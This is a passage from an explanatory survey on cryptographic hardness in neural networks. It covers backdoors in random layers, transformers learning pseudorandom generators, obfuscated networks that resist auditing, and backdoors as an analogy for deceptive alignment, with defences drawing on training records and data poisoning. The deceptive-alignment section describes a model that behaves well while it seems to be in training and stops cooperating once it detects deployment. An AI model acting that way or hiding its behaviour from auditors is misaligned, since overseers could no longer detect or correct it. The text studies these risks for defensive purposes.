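Almost every training run begins with random weights, which can create cryptographic hardness even if nobody tampers with them. Bogdanov and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in a random compressing layer, point out that their theorem also has consequences for networks of the same kind that have no planted backdoor.

An honest random matrix also maps some vectors of +1s and −1s almost to zero. Consider a layer that compresses a million inputs to 10,000, with the unstated constants in both of the following estimates set to 1. The best such vectors shrink every output entry to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its normal size, while the best known efficient algorithm, by Bansal and Spencer, finds vectors that shrink the entries to about a tenth of normal. So an honest network that meets the theorem's conditions has pairs of very different inputs with nearly identical outputs,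 but any efficient algorithm that can find such a pair also solves worst-case lattice problems.

Bogdanov and colleagues find this remarkable because cryptographic hardness usually takes careful design, and nobody designed random compression to hide anything. Most cryptosystems do arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups or polynomial rings, and a small change can destroy their security.

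The example is a narrow exception to the idea that only a deliberate designer can make a network cryptographically hard. Finding colliding inputs is hard, but predicting outputs is not, since a customer who could query the layer alone would learn it completely from a million inputs, each with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Without a planted key, nobody can exploit the collisions either. The data contribute nothing to the hardness, because training never changes this layer. In an ordinary network, training does change the first layer, and the usual ReLU units don't meet the theorem's other conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the result holds for a broader class of compressing matrices, but they have not proved it.

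### Learning pseudorandom numbers

Other researchers have measured how much pseudorandom structure a transformer can learn from data. They used pseudorandom number generators, which stretch a short seed into a long sequence. The generators in simulations and games are built for speed and only have to pass standard statistical tests, while a cryptographic generator has to pass every polynomial-time test. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recounts that Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes every such test exactly when no efficient algorithm can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

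The simplest common type, the linear congruential generator, computes each number from the last by the rule

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + c modulo m.

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence starting from 1 is 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, ... The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders modulo 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2, although the sequence looks irregular. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), transformers learned such generators for m up to 2³² and could continue sequences with values of a and c absent from their training data. They did so by factorising m and working with the digits of each number separately.

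Permuted congruential generators, one of which is the default in the Python library NumPy, hide these patterns by scrambling and cutting off bits. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to about 50 million parameters on versions with m between 2¹⁴ and 2²². To predict a new sequence with 90% accuracy, a model first needed about ½√m of its numbers, which is 128 for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². In a related test without scrambling, the generator output only one bit of each number, and a model still reached 95% accuracy after 256 outputs with m = 2¹⁶.

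Training became difficult as m grew. At m = 2²⁰, a model trained from scratch was still at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. Training succeeded when it started from a model that had already learned a smaller m.

NumPy's generator has m = 2¹²⁸. If the ½√m rule continued that far, a model would need 2⁶³ numbers, or about nine quintillion, to predict the next one. But a conventional attack published in 2020 breaks this generator with only 64 outputs and at most about 20,000 hours of processor time, if the attacker knows the multiplier a.

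Another popular generator, the Mersenne Twister, computes each new state from the ones 624, 623 and 227 places earlier. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a neural network that learned to predict it and whose trained weights relied on the same three states. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) reports 70–80% accuracy for a small GPT-2 model on outputs reduced to 8 or 12 bits. It gives few details of the test data, so this result is weak evidence.

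In all these generators, a simple rule links each state to earlier ones, and researchers could predict them by conventional methods before they tried transformers. Without the key, no one can efficiently exploit any relation between a PRF's outputs, even if they can choose the inputs instead of only seeing outputs in sequence. A transformer that learned to predict a cryptographic generator would have broken it, and Tao and Barkeshli leave such generators to future work. The successes so far therefore don't weaken the hardness results. Conventional attacks easily handle larger m, so the difficulties at those sizes are evidence about gradient descent.

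### Obfuscation that nobody intended

Training may also build structures that no label specifies. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their own construction, an obfuscated program with a punctured PRF key. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, where it departs from its usual behaviour on a few rare inputs and an auditor can't recognise the cause in its weights. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* observes that people still don't understand how most trained networks work internally, despite years of attempts to reverse-engineer them.

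But this looser kind of obfuscation has no guarantee. Better tools may be able to interpret weights that people can't understand today, whereas a program hidden by indistinguishability obfuscation would resist every efficient tool if the assumptions hold. Christiano and colleagues give no example of a naturally trained network that is hard to audit in the formal sense. Their theorem is a reason not to assume that auditing always works, but it provides little evidence about how often auditing would fail.

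### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned AI system works out what its training rewards and behaves well as long as it appears to be in training. When it finds clues that training is over, it stops cooperating. The analogy maps this onto the game in which a defender has to catch a trigger at run time:

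| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Attacker | The training process |
| Distribution of inputs | The training data |
| Honest function | A model that always cooperates |
| Backdoored function | A deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger | An input with clues that training is over |

Training helps the defender in one respect, because it would correct a deceptive model that differed from the cooperative one on many training inputs. For example, a difference that occurs on one in a million inputs would appear about 1,000 times in a billion training examples. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, it is therefore reasonable to assume that the two models differ on fewer than one in N inputs. Under that assumption, a defender with unlimited time can catch almost every trigger in the game.

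The analogy fails because the trigger in the game is chosen at random, while a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is in training. The voting defence works because a random trigger rarely appears in the samples on which the defender trains new predictors. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would work against deception, since whatever made the first model deceptive could easily make a newly trained one deceptive too. Methods that push a model towards simpler behaviour might not help either, because they may favour general goal-directed reasoning.

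They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which examine how a model reached its answer. A deceptive model has to detect somehow that it is no longer in training. A defence might find the mechanism that does this, since that mechanism would be active on triggers and inactive on most other inputs. So far they have few examples of such defences apart from the one for decision trees.

Replacing the random trigger with something more realistic is difficult. An attacker without any restrictions always wins the game, and any particular restriction may be one that real training does not obey. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* suggests several alternatives to try:

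- The honest function has to be one that a learner would get from a dataset.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but it has to meet a formal condition that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited amount of computing power.
- The defender can see a record of the attacker's computation.

### What records of training could add

Developers can keep a model's training data and intermediate versions, which are the equivalent of a record of the attacker's computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might help an auditor of an obfuscated network, much as the original PRF key would help the defender in the obfuscation attack.

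The PRF key is a short string that directly gives the correct output for any input. A record of ordinary training consists of a huge number of small changes to the weights. One can hope that a defender could get a similar answer from this record, but that is unproven, and Christiano and colleagues don't show how to do it.

Records are more clearly useful against deliberate tampering, but they have to cover the route the attacker used. If the attacker only poisoned the labels, the stored dataset contains the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs, although the defender still has to pick them out. If the backdoor was introduced through the random numbers or a later change to the network, the records have to cover those steps too, as a proof of training would.

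Data created during training needs particular care. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* considers an attacker who uses the partly trained model to craft examples that look harmless. It recommends that companies add such data only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Kaneko's lemma gives no protection if the attacker tailors the inputs to a secret key, because the inputs as well as the labels then carry information about the key.
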